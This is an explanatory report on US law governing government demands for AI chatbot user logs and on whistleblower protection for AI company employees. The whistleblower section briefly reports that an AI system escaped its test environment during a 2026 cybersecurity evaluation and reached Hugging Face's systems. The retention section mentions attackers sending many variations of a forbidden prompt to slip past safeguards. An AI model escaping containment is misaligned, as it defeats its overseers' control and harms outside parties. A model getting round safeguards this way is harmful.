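# Government access to AI companies' user logs and legal protection for AI whistleblowers

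## User logs, legal demands and whistleblowing: the basics

Governments may want two kinds of information from companies that run AI chatbots. The first is records of how customers use the systems, including the questions they ask, the files they upload and the times they log in. The second is what employees know about the systems, such as how a new model behaved in testing and which safeguards failed. Governments get this information mainly through orders that require a company to hand over records and through employees who report what they have seen.

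An order is legally binding, but it mostly helps officials who already know what to ask for. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, requires American agencies to specify the categories of records they want, the user account and the period. A detective with a suspect and a date can do that. An official who worries that a new model might help somebody build a weapon has no account to name, and the relevant evidence may be in an internal test report that nobody outside the company has heard of. Regulators and legislatures can demand company documents as well as user records, but they also need some hint of a problem. An employee who has read the test report can provide that hint, if the law makes it safe enough to do so.

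### What a provider records

A user log is the record that an AI company keeps of a person's use of its service. It contains content data, which is what the user and the system wrote or uploaded, and non-content data, which is all the information about the account and its use. Much of the legal treatment of a log depends on this distinction. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI lists text and files that users put into its services or receive from them as examples of content, and a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as examples of non-content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, makes the same distinction in its report for the same period.

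Besides a name and credit card details, the non-content data that OpenAI collects includes the user's internet address, browser and device type, the date and time of each request, the features used and the device's general location, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also includes a more precise location if the user chooses to share it. These records can place a particular person at a particular location and time, which may be all an investigator needs, even though they don't reveal what the person asked. The content covered by the policy includes prompts, images, audio, video and data from other services that the user has connected to ChatGPT, so a log may hold material that the user never typed into a chat.

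Some records don't fit clearly under either label. AI companies use automated systems called classifiers to score conversations for signs of misuse, and they store the scores. A high score for weapons-related misuse reveals something about the substance of a chat even though it contains none of the user's words. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's definitions mention such scores.

The type of account also matters because it determines who else holds the log and who can read it. With a consumer account, the provider deals directly with the user. An employer or other organisation buys a business account, and its administrators may be able to read what staff write, as OpenAI warns users in its privacy policy. An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's own software send prompts to a model and receive the answers, so someone who uses a shop's help assistant may be talking to an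 OpenAI model without having an OpenAI account.

Contracts with the customer, rather than the consumer privacy policy, govern the content of business and API accounts. A government seeking a conversation from one of these accounts could ask either the AI company or its customer for it. Anthropic says an agency should go directly to the customer wherever possible.

### How long the records last

A company can hand over only the data it still has, so its retention rules limit what any legal demand can obtain. The main rules for consumer accounts appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers the Gemini chatbot.

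| Company | Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saved ChatGPT chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Claude chat after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Chat that automated systems flag as a violation of the rules | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Chats from users who allow training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
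| Google | Saved Gemini chat | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Google | Temporary chat | 72 hours |
| Google | Chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |

A ChatGPT or Claude conversation that a user deletes on 1 January is ordinarily gone from the company's systems by the end of the month, but there are broad exceptions. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete files that the user or the system saved separately, and archiving a conversation does not shorten the time it is kept. If OpenAI bans an account or particular content for breaking its usage policies, it may keep the data to prevent further abuse, so the conversations most likely to interest the police are among those most likely to be kept after deletion.

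Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, so deleting the account's history does not remove these de-identified copies. OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise likewise excludes chats it has already separated from the account. Such copies are harder to obtain with a demand that names an account, because the company has removed the link between them and the account. The text may still identify the user, since people put their names, addresses and employers into prompts.

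Temporary chats (Anthropic calls its version "incognito") stay out of the visible history, and the companies do not train models on them by default. This protects a user from somebody who later opens the app on the same computer. But the companies keep a copy on their servers for a while, so the feature gives little protection against a search warrant that arrives within the retention period. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can also draw on previously saved memories unless the user turns personalisation off, according to OpenAI's consumer FAQ.

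Legal demands can also delay the deletion of user data. When OpenAI receives a lawful subpoena, it may keep the data for as long as the legal obligation lasts. An American agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency prepares its paperwork, and OpenAI will extend that period once, for another 90 days. A preservation request does not entitle the agency to see the data. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. Courts can go further by issuing a preservation order, and in the New York Times's lawsuit one such order required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

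Business and API customers can often negotiate shorter periods. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some API features store conversations or files until the customer deletes them. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have "zero data retention", under which the company leaves their content out of the abuse logs. Even then, it keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and features that do not qualify may still store content. Account, billing and usage data do not count as customer content, so a customer with zero retention still generates these records. Anthropic's standard period for API traffic is also 30 days, with the same two-year and seven-year exceptions for flagged material, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

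In 2026 the trend has been to retain more user logs for the most capable models. Since 9 June Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention by default for what it calls covered models, a list that grew in November to include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The reason is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. This safety argument is reasonable, but the logs kept to catch misuse can also be obtained with a warrant.

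Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention on its Fable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a longer-term solution that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, under their own encryption keys. An investigator who wanted those logs would presumably have to seek them from the customer.

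### Compelled and voluntary disclosure

Legal process is the general name for formal demands with legal force. In the United States the demands form a ladder, on which the intrusive steps require more justification:

- A subpoena is a demand for records that an agency can usually send without asking a judge first.
- A court order, in this context, comes from a judge who has seen some justification for the demand, though less than a warrant requires.
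- A search warrant comes from a judge who has found probable cause, roughly a fair likelihood that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and it states what officers may search and seize.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, sets which of these three steps the government must take to get each kind of data. In practice, the large providers divide data into content and non-content. OpenAI accepts any of the three for non-content data but requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives the police content. Microsoft does the same with its customers' data.

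Demands for non-content data are more common than demands for content. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 demands for non-content data and disclosed data in 146 cases. It also received 75 demands for content, 62 of which led to disclosure. In the first half of 2026, non-content requests rose to 620 and content requests to 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received far fewer, with 20 non-content requests and two content requests in the second half of 2025. These counts understate how often authorities obtain chats, because investigators can sometimes get them without going through the company. Digital Trends describes a Missouri case in which a man suspected of damaging 17 cars let the police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible.

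All of these demands lead to compelled disclosure, in which the company hands over data because the law requires it. A company can also make a voluntary disclosure. The standard example is an emergency disclosure, made without legal process because the company believes that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. An agency that asks OpenAI for one must explain the danger, how the data would help avert it, and why there is no time to get a formal order. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case.

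OpenAI's privacy policy gives the company much broader discretion than its request policy, which permits disclosure only under legal process or in an emergency. Under the privacy policy, OpenAI can share personal data with authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that somebody has violated its terms or the law. The most likely way to reconcile the two policies is that the narrower one applies when officials ask for data, while the broader one covers disclosures that OpenAI initiates.

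### Whistleblowers and the law of employment

Most American employees work at will, meaning their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids that reason. Whistleblower protection is an exception to this rule and applies only where legislators or courts have established it.

A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to somebody who might act on it, such as a manager, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. The law can treat the same report differently depending on who receives it. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish an employee for making. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to an employee because of a protected disclosure.

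The relevant statute determines whether a report counts as a protected disclosure. If it does not, an employer can generally dismiss an at-will employee for making the report, however accurate and important it was.

American whistleblower laws covering private employers mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many were passed after scandals. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article in favour of new federal protections, cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. An accountant who reports fraud is describing something that has already happened and is illegal, whereas a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe is usually making a forecast, and the company may be breaking no law by building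 or releasing the model. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in protection in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

During a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's technology escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. Breaking into another company's computers may well be illegal, but when a warning would have been useful, no break-in had happened, and the employee could have reported only a test environment that seemed too weak.

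Lawmakers have had some reason to limit whistleblower protection to reports of lawbreaking. A court can check whether an employee reasonably believed that a company was breaking a particular law, but "danger" is vaguer. Employers also have a legitimate interest in keeping unfinished research confidential. Federal law nevertheless offers a workable alternative. For decades it has protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if they cannot point to a broken law. That statute does not cover most of the people who build and test the most capable AI models, because they work for private companies.

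## How investigators obtain chat logs

The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703) sets out what American investigators need before they can make a company hand over a user's records. Suppose a detective knows a suspect's email address and believes the suspect uses ChatGPT, but doesn't know what is in the chats. The detective will probably begin with demands that need little justification and use the answers to support more intrusive ones. The Act does not require this order, and an investigator who already has probable cause can apply for a warrant on the first day.

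### From preservation letter to warrant

The suspect may delete the chats, so the detective can first send the company a preservation letter under section 2703(f). The letter requires the company to keep the records it already holds for the account, including their content. No judge reviews the letter, and the detective doesn't have to show any grounds for suspicion. OpenAI reserves the right to tell the user about such a letter "when circumstances warrant", so sending one carries a small risk of alerting the suspect.

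Investigators can use a subpoena to learn who owns an account. The Stored Communications Act lists the records a subpoena covers: the customer's name and address, the times and lengths of sessions, the start date and types of service, the phone number or other identifier (including a temporarily assigned internet address), and the means of payment, including any card or bank account number. A grand jury can issue the subpoena, and so can an agency authorized by statute. The Act adds no test of its own, so ordinary subpoena law applies. The records must be relevant to the investigation, and a judge normally reviews their relevance only if somebody objects. Investigators can then ask the internet provider whose connection was using a particular internet address at the time of a login.

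Investigators need at least a court order under section 2703(d) to obtain non-content records outside that list, such as the browser and device behind each request. The detective must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are "relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation". USENIX's *Section 2703(d) Court Orders*, a set of lecture slides, describes this standard as lower than probable cause. A bank statement showing that the suspect paid for ChatGPT in the week of a fraud might support an order for the account's access records, but on its own it would be unlikely to persuade a judge that the chats contain evidence of the fraud. OpenAI's policy does not make this distinction between kinds of non-content data, but it requires legal process valid under American law, so the Act's distinction presumably still applies.

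Investigators need a search warrant to obtain the chats themselves, at least under the policies of the largest companies. An officer swears to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether they amount to probable cause. If the judge issues the warrant, officers send it to the company rather than searching its servers themselves. The company's staff extract the data and send it to the officers, who then read it.

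The content of chat logs can show what a suspect was thinking about as well as what he did. In a prosecution over the Lachman and Palisades fires in California, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

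Investigators may also need a warrant to obtain the safety scores that AI companies attach to conversations, because the Act's definition of contents includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The opposing argument is that the scores are more like business records about the account, because the company produced them for its own purposes.

### Review, production and notice

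OpenAI takes government demands through an online portal run by Kodex. The agency must specify the account, the records and the period, and give the responsible officer's name and contact details and a date by which it wants the data. OpenAI provides only what the legal process specifies. Anthropic uses a form, described in its *Law enforcement requests*, to ask for similar details about the agency, along with the nature of the inquiry, a copy of the subpoena or warrant and, if a child-safety report led to the investigation, that report's number.

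Anthropic promises to challenge or reject demands that are "overly broad, vague, or otherwise legally deficient". OpenAI's policy for government requests contains no such promise, although its conditions give the company a reason to send back a demand for "all records" with no dates. But OpenAI (2026) says explicitly in its rules for civil lawsuits that it may object to, narrow or decline requests that are overbroad or disproportionate.

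If an agency will not narrow its demand, the company can challenge it in court. Section 2703(d) allows a judge to cancel or modify an order when the records are unusually voluminous or compliance would be unduly burdensome. Neither company's reports describe such a challenge.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a looser policy than OpenAI. It requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" and has no separate rule for content. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) calls this wording ambiguous. The FBI nevertheless used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts from xAI.

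After producing the data, a company may ask the government to reimburse it for the cost of doing so. The Act does not require the government to notify customers when it obtains their non-content records, or when it obtains content with a warrant. In most cases, then, users learn of a demand only if the company tells them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they notify users about demands for their data unless the law prohibits it, and OpenAI promises to do so before it discloses anything. Advance notice lets the user ask a court to block the demand before the company hands over the data. Both companies make exceptions for emergencies. OpenAI also makes an exception when notice would be counterproductive, for instance because someone has broken into the account and would receive the message.

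An agency that wants secrecy can ask a judge for a nondisclosure order under section 2705(b), in the Act's chapter of the U.S. Code (2010). The judge must find reason to believe that telling the user would have at least one of these results:

- danger to somebody's life or physical safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of evidence or tampering with it
- intimidation of potential witnesses
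- serious harm to the investigation in some other way, or undue delay of a trial.

The last ground is broad. The section sets no maximum length for the order, which lasts as long as the judge considers appropriate. OpenAI says it tells the user once the order has expired.

Until then, only the company can object on the user's behalf. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn asked in October 2025 whether OpenAI would contest demands that came with a nondisclosure order, and whether it had ever tried to get such an order lifted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many nondisclosure orders it receives, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies keep their promise to notify users.

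### The 2025 Homeland Security warrant

Pfefferkorn was writing about a case that Forbes had just found in court records unsealed in Maine. Forbes described it as the first known federal search warrant for user data from OpenAI. It may not have been the first, because OpenAI had already reported 21 demands for content in 2024, and courts often keep warrants sealed while an investigation continues.

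Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites hosting child sexual abuse material. While chatting online with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. In another exchange, ChatGPT wrote a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

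These chats had nothing to do with the crime, but the agents used them to identify the suspect's account. Their warrant described the account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, the approximate date the suspect entered it (18 April 2025) and the text of ChatGPT's responses. Many people could have typed a similar question, but it is very unlikely that two of them also received the same long answers, so the case is a narrow example of a reverse prompt warrant. Pfefferkorn, who is generally critical of reverse searches, thought the warrant was properly limited to one user and that the affidavit contained ample evidence against him.

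According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant required OpenAI to disclose the user's names, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for April 2025. Pfefferkorn cites Forbes as reporting that the warrant also covered payment data and details of the user's other ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by sending an Excel spreadsheet. Its contents are not public, so people outside the case cannot tell whether it included any chats.

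Accounts differ on how much the agents already knew. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, relying on Forbes, reports that they did not ask OpenAI for identifying information because they believed they had already identified the suspect. He had told the undercover agent where he had lived, that he worked for a military base, and that he hoped to join the military but was too heavy to be accepted. Those details led the agents to a 36-year-old who had worked at a US Air Force base in Germany, and military recruiters confirmed the details about his weight.

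The Congressional Research Service, which describes the affidavit itself, says the agents knew only an online username when they applied for the warrant. Its account is the better guide to what they requested, since they asked for the user's names and internet addresses, which are identifying information. The two accounts may also describe different points in the investigation. The clues about the suspect's weight come from a separate document, the criminal complaint, and agents could have put them together while the warrant was under way. If so, the ChatGPT data may have confirmed an identification that agents had already made through ordinary detective work.

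### Does the Act cover chatbots?

In the affidavit, the Homeland Security agent cited the Stored Communications Act as the court's authority for the warrant. Whether the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. It regulates only two kinds of provider, which Congress defined in 1986. An electronic communication service (ECS) gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Email is the standard example of an ECS, and cloud storage is a modern example of an RCS. A company can be an ECS for some data and an RCS for other data.

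The classification determines the least the government must do under the Act to obtain content. The U.S. Code gives the following minimums:

| Status of the provider | Minimum legal process for content |
|---|---|
| ECS, content in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less | Warrant |
| ECS, content in electronic storage for more than 180 days | Subpoena or 2703(d) order with notice to the user, which a court may delay; or a warrant without notice |
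| RCS, content of any age | The same as for older ECS content |
| Neither | None in the Act |

McCutcheon (2024) criticises the 180-day line as unprincipled and argues that this part of the Act is unconstitutional. Prosecutors have had little use for the weaker options since 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in Warshak that the government needs a warrant for email. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Chatrie makes those options even harder to defend, since the majority called emails and documents on other companies' servers "private materials", according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. But neither case was about chatbots, and the Act's protection matters more where the Constitution's is in doubt.

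ChatGPT seems to meet the Stored Communications Act's definition of an electronic communication service (ECS), because users send prompts and receive answers over the internet. One objection is that the user isn't communicating with another person. Pell and Salgado reply in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) that Congress defined an electronic communication broadly enough to include data that people upload for their own use, so a prompt qualifies. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and that they have counted search queries as contents.

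These arguments establish that a prompt is a communication, but the company must also provide the communication service. In 2005, a federal court held that operating a website that received electronic communications did not make JetBlue a provider of an electronic communication service. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* states the general rule that the Act does not apply to records held by a party to the communication. If a person chatting with ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI, OpenAI is such a party.

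The ECS reading has a second weakness. The strict warrant rule protects only content in "electronic storage", which the statute defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. A saved chat history is a working copy that the user can open at any time. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a court treated Facebook and MySpace as an ECS for messages the recipient had not opened and as an RCS for those already opened. Users normally read a chatbot's answer as it appears, so under that approach nearly every saved chat would fall under the RCS rules.

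A chatbot company is arguably a remote computing service (RCS), because it processes the customer's text and stores the result. Section 2703(b) also covers material created "by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, 1986 wording that fits a chatbot's answer well. This reading can apply even if OpenAI is considered a party to the conversation, because a company can process a customer's data on the customer's behalf.

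The section covers content only if the company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer and has no authority to access it for other services. Many AI companies train new models on consumer chats, which is hard to describe as a service to the person who wrote them. In 2024, according to the legal publication Lawfare, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to find that content held by Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because the companies used it for their own business. The state's supreme court later agreed to review the case, and the appeals court's view does not bind federal judges. If other courts adopted that view, a user who had turned training off would have more statutory protection than one who had left it on, and business customers whose contracts forbid training would have even more.

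RCS is a better description of a chatbot company than ECS, and the training clause is the main obstacle to that reading. Most commentators expect courts to apply the Act to chatbot companies under at least one of the two definitions. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* simply lists OpenAI with Google and Verizon as a covered provider. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 conference panel, records agreement that many chatbots are probably both an ECS and an RCS, along with a warning that the outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

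Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) also favours both labels but acknowledges that no reported decision resolves the question. Part of its argument is weak because it treats the settlement of *Frank v. Gaos*, a lawsuit over Google search queries, as recognition that the Act protects such queries. Parties settle for many reasons, and a settlement does not decide any question of law.

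If a chatbot provider is neither an ECS nor an RCS, its users lose several things:

- The Act no longer sets a minimum for government demands, so an agency could try a subpoena for chats and leave the company or the user to argue that the Constitution requires a warrant.
- The Act's ban on giving content to outsiders disappears too, including its protection against subpoenas in civil lawsuits.
- Users can no longer sue under the Act for violations.

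The government would also lose the ability to use the Act to require preservation or seek nondisclosure orders, because those powers apply only to the same two kinds of provider. Other laws use the Act's definitions of these providers. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, notes that the definitions help determine the reach of foreign-intelligence surveillance and of the rules on cross-border access to data.

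The Homeland Security case shows why the question can stay open for so long. The agent cited the provisions for an ECS, for an RCS and for non-content records, and he didn't have to choose between them because a warrant is sufficient under all three. Pfefferkorn reads the citations as a sign that the federal government considers OpenAI covered, but concedes that the agent may just have copied his usual template for email.

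Defendants have little reason to raise the issue either. The Act doesn't require courts to exclude evidence that police obtain in violation of it, so a defendant who wants chats kept out of a trial has to rely on the Constitution. Pell and Salgado propose one warrant rule for all content, a modern definition of "processing services", better notice to users and the exclusion of evidence after specified violations.

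### What the published counts show

OpenAI publishes its figures every six months. These are its counts for 2024, the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, with disclosure rates worked out from them:

| Period | Type of request | Received | Data disclosed | Disclosure rate | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2024 | Non-content | 29 | 18 | 62% | 49 |
| | Content | 8 | 6 | 75% | 11 |
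| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| July–Dec 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 75% | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 | 77% | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| July–Dec 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 65% | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 83% | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Jan–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | Not stated | – | Not stated |
| | Content | 146 | Not stated | – | Not stated |
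| | Emergency | 28 | Not stated | – | Not stated |

Requests of all types rose from 37 in the first half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, a 21-fold increase in two years. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, non-content requests grew 3.9 times and content requests grew 5.8 times. Over the next six months, non-content requests grew another 2.8 times and content requests another 1.9 times.

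Pfefferkorn had predicted this kind of growth because she expected other agencies to make requests too once they learned that OpenAI held useful data and complied with valid demands. The figures fit her prediction, but ChatGPT's popularity may also explain part of the rise. The number of requests is still small for a service of this size. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so OpenAI received roughly one request for every 2.6 million of them in that half-year.

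OpenAI has disclosed data more often in response to content demands than non-content ones, even though content is more sensitive. This is probably because a judge has already examined a warrant application, while a subpoena can contain little more than a name. OpenAI warns in its rules for civil cases that it may be unable to find an account from a name, internet address, street address or phone number alone, and the police presumably have the same problem. If the disclosure rates of late 2025 continued, OpenAI would have handed over data in about 400 non-content cases and 120 content cases in the first half of 2026.

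Anthropic's numbers are much lower. It received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it provided data in response to both of the content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and to seven of the 20 non-content requests, which covered 55 accounts. The 35% rate for non-content requests is about half of OpenAI's, but with only 20 requests, a few defective subpoenas could explain the gap. Anthropic's transparency page, updated on 23 July, listed no figures for 2026.

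A disclosure rate is a poor measure of how hard a company resists. When OpenAI disclosed nothing, it may have rejected the demand, failed to find the account or held no data, or the agency may have withdrawn its request. When it disclosed data, it may have provided everything the agency requested or persuaded the agency to accept only part of it. Other technology companies publish more detail. Apple counts the requests it challenges or rejects, and Oracle (2026) separates administrative subpoenas, grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. A similar breakdown from OpenAI could show how many of its 620 non-content demands had come before a judge.

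The companies' main counts exclude chats that police get from a suspect's phone or an employer, reports that the companies send to the authorities on their own initiative, and national-security demands, which the companies report separately in wide ranges. OpenAI does not break its figures down by country. The number of accounts does not indicate how much the government read, since one account can contain a single question or several years of daily conversation.

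## What the Fourth Amendment and legal privilege protect

If courts decide that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution will be a user's main protection against a police subpoena for chats. The amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. As the litigator Fallon (2026) summarises it, officials generally need a warrant based on probable cause before they search people, their homes or their belongings. The amendment does not restrict a company that reads its users' chats on its own initiative.

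Fourth Amendment protection depends on whether obtaining a chat log counts as a "search". Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on protected property or invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The Supreme Court adopted the privacy test in 1967 in Katz v. United States, a wiretapping case. If users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats, the Constitution does not require a warrant, even if the chats feel private to them.

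### Probable cause and particularity

A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, which means a "fair probability" that officers will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The Supreme Court restated the standard in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location data. The judge must find it likely both that the place holds the material and that the material would help catch or convict someone. Judges do not express this probability as a percentage.

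The warrant must also be particular: it must describe what officers may search and seize closely enough to stop them from rummaging. For a chat log, this mostly means specifying the account, dates and subjects. A warrant for a suspect's chats about a loan application in March is much easier to defend than one for everything he has ever typed, which might include his medical worries and arguments with his wife.

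Even under a valid warrant, a few relevant messages may not entitle agents to a whole conversation. In *United States v. Chu*, agents investigating the former head of a car-loan company searched his messages by keyword. When a few messages in a thread were relevant, they marked the whole thread as covered by the warrant, including messages with close family and from well outside the period under investigation. Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled that this went beyond the warrant and excluded some of the threads, according to Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026). He accepted that agents may keep extra messages for context. The case involved text messages, but a ChatGPT conversation can also run for months and change subject many times, so defendants will probably make the same argument about chat logs.

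### The third-party doctrine

The biggest obstacle to constitutional protection for chat logs is the third-party doctrine, the rule that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to somebody else. The Supreme Court established it in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Miller*, the Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over the cancelled cheques and deposit slips that investigators obtained from his bank. It reasoned that by revealing his affairs to the bank, he had taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline.

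Taken literally, the third-party doctrine would remove constitutional protection from most of what people keep online, because nearly all of it sits on a company's servers. Courts have resisted that result. In Warshak, a 2010 email case, the Sixth Circuit found that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in messages stored with a commercial provider. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but Pfefferkorn notes that technology companies now routinely insist on a warrant before handing over content.

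The Supreme Court set its own limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply *Miller* and *Smith* because location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers do, and because people can hardly live without a phone and so don't "share" their location with the phone company in the ordinary sense. The Court called its decision narrow and left both older cases standing.

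### Chatrie v. United States

The Court went further on 29 June 2026, in a case that began in May 2019 when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which police use to find out from a company whose phones were in a given place at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Officers then picked nine of these users and received data on two hours of their movements. Finally, they asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's.

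Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for five of them. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Kagan answered that the amount is irrelevant, since an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She answered the argument about choice by pointing out that almost everything on a smartphone, including email and calendars, requires the user to opt in to something. She also compared Location History to a personal journal that users consult and edit, and to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

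The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, which must consider probable cause and particularity at every step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the last two steps unconstitutional because officers chose whose data to examine without going back to a judge.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, call the decision one of the Court's most important Fourth Amendment rulings this century. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, expected it to upset the law on every other kind of digital record. Writing only for himself on this point, he asked whether the police would now need a warrant for a person's Google search history. He thought existing law did not require one, but he doubted that the new ruling's limits would last.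 The majority did not address search histories, and no justice mentioned chatbots.

### Are chat logs more like bank records or email?

According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal court appeared to have decided as of May 2026 whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The holding in Chatrie covers only phone location data, so it did not settle the question.

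The argument against protection is that users choose to type their chats to a company whose privacy policy warns that it may disclose them to the authorities. Alito made much the same argument about Google. Because Google used location data for its own advertising and told users that it might share the data with the police, he considered it a party to a business relationship, like the bank in Miller, rather than a neutral custodian. The argument fits AI companies that train new models on their customers' chats.

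Email is also an imperfect comparison. The government can argue, as it can under the Stored Communications Act, that a chatbot user is writing to the company itself, and people have always run the risk that whoever they talk to will go to the police.

Search engines are a closer comparison. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that people who search Google without taking steps to protect their privacy generally can't reasonably expect the records to stay private. Fallon sees the ruling as a sign that some courts still aggressively apply the third-party doctrine to digital data.

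Supporters of protection emphasise what chats contain. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), an article for defence lawyers, argues that a search query is usually a few words, but a prompt may be a paragraph in which the user explains a motive, a sequence of events and a state of mind. The article combines Warshak, which protects stored content, with Chatrie, which rejects the idea that people give up all privacy in their data by using a company's service. The conference panel summarised by Perkins Coie relied on Carpenter instead, arguing that chatbots have become as integral to modern life as phones.

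The panel's argument is the weaker of the two, because many people still manage without a chatbot. But Chatrie makes necessity less important. The government pointed out that only about a third of Google account holders had turned on Location History, and Kagan refused to make constitutional rights depend on a feature's popularity. Chatrie also weakens the argument that a chatbot company is the recipient of the message, because the Court protected location data that Google had received and used to improve its apps.

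Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote in Chatrie, used different reasoning that might also protect chats. He would drop the privacy test and ask whether the data belonged to the user. Google's terms described the location history as the user's information and allowed the user to edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it the user's property, even though Google stored it and could use it for some purposes. Chatbot users can usually delete their conversations too. Under this approach, protection could depend on the wording of each company's contract and on state property law.

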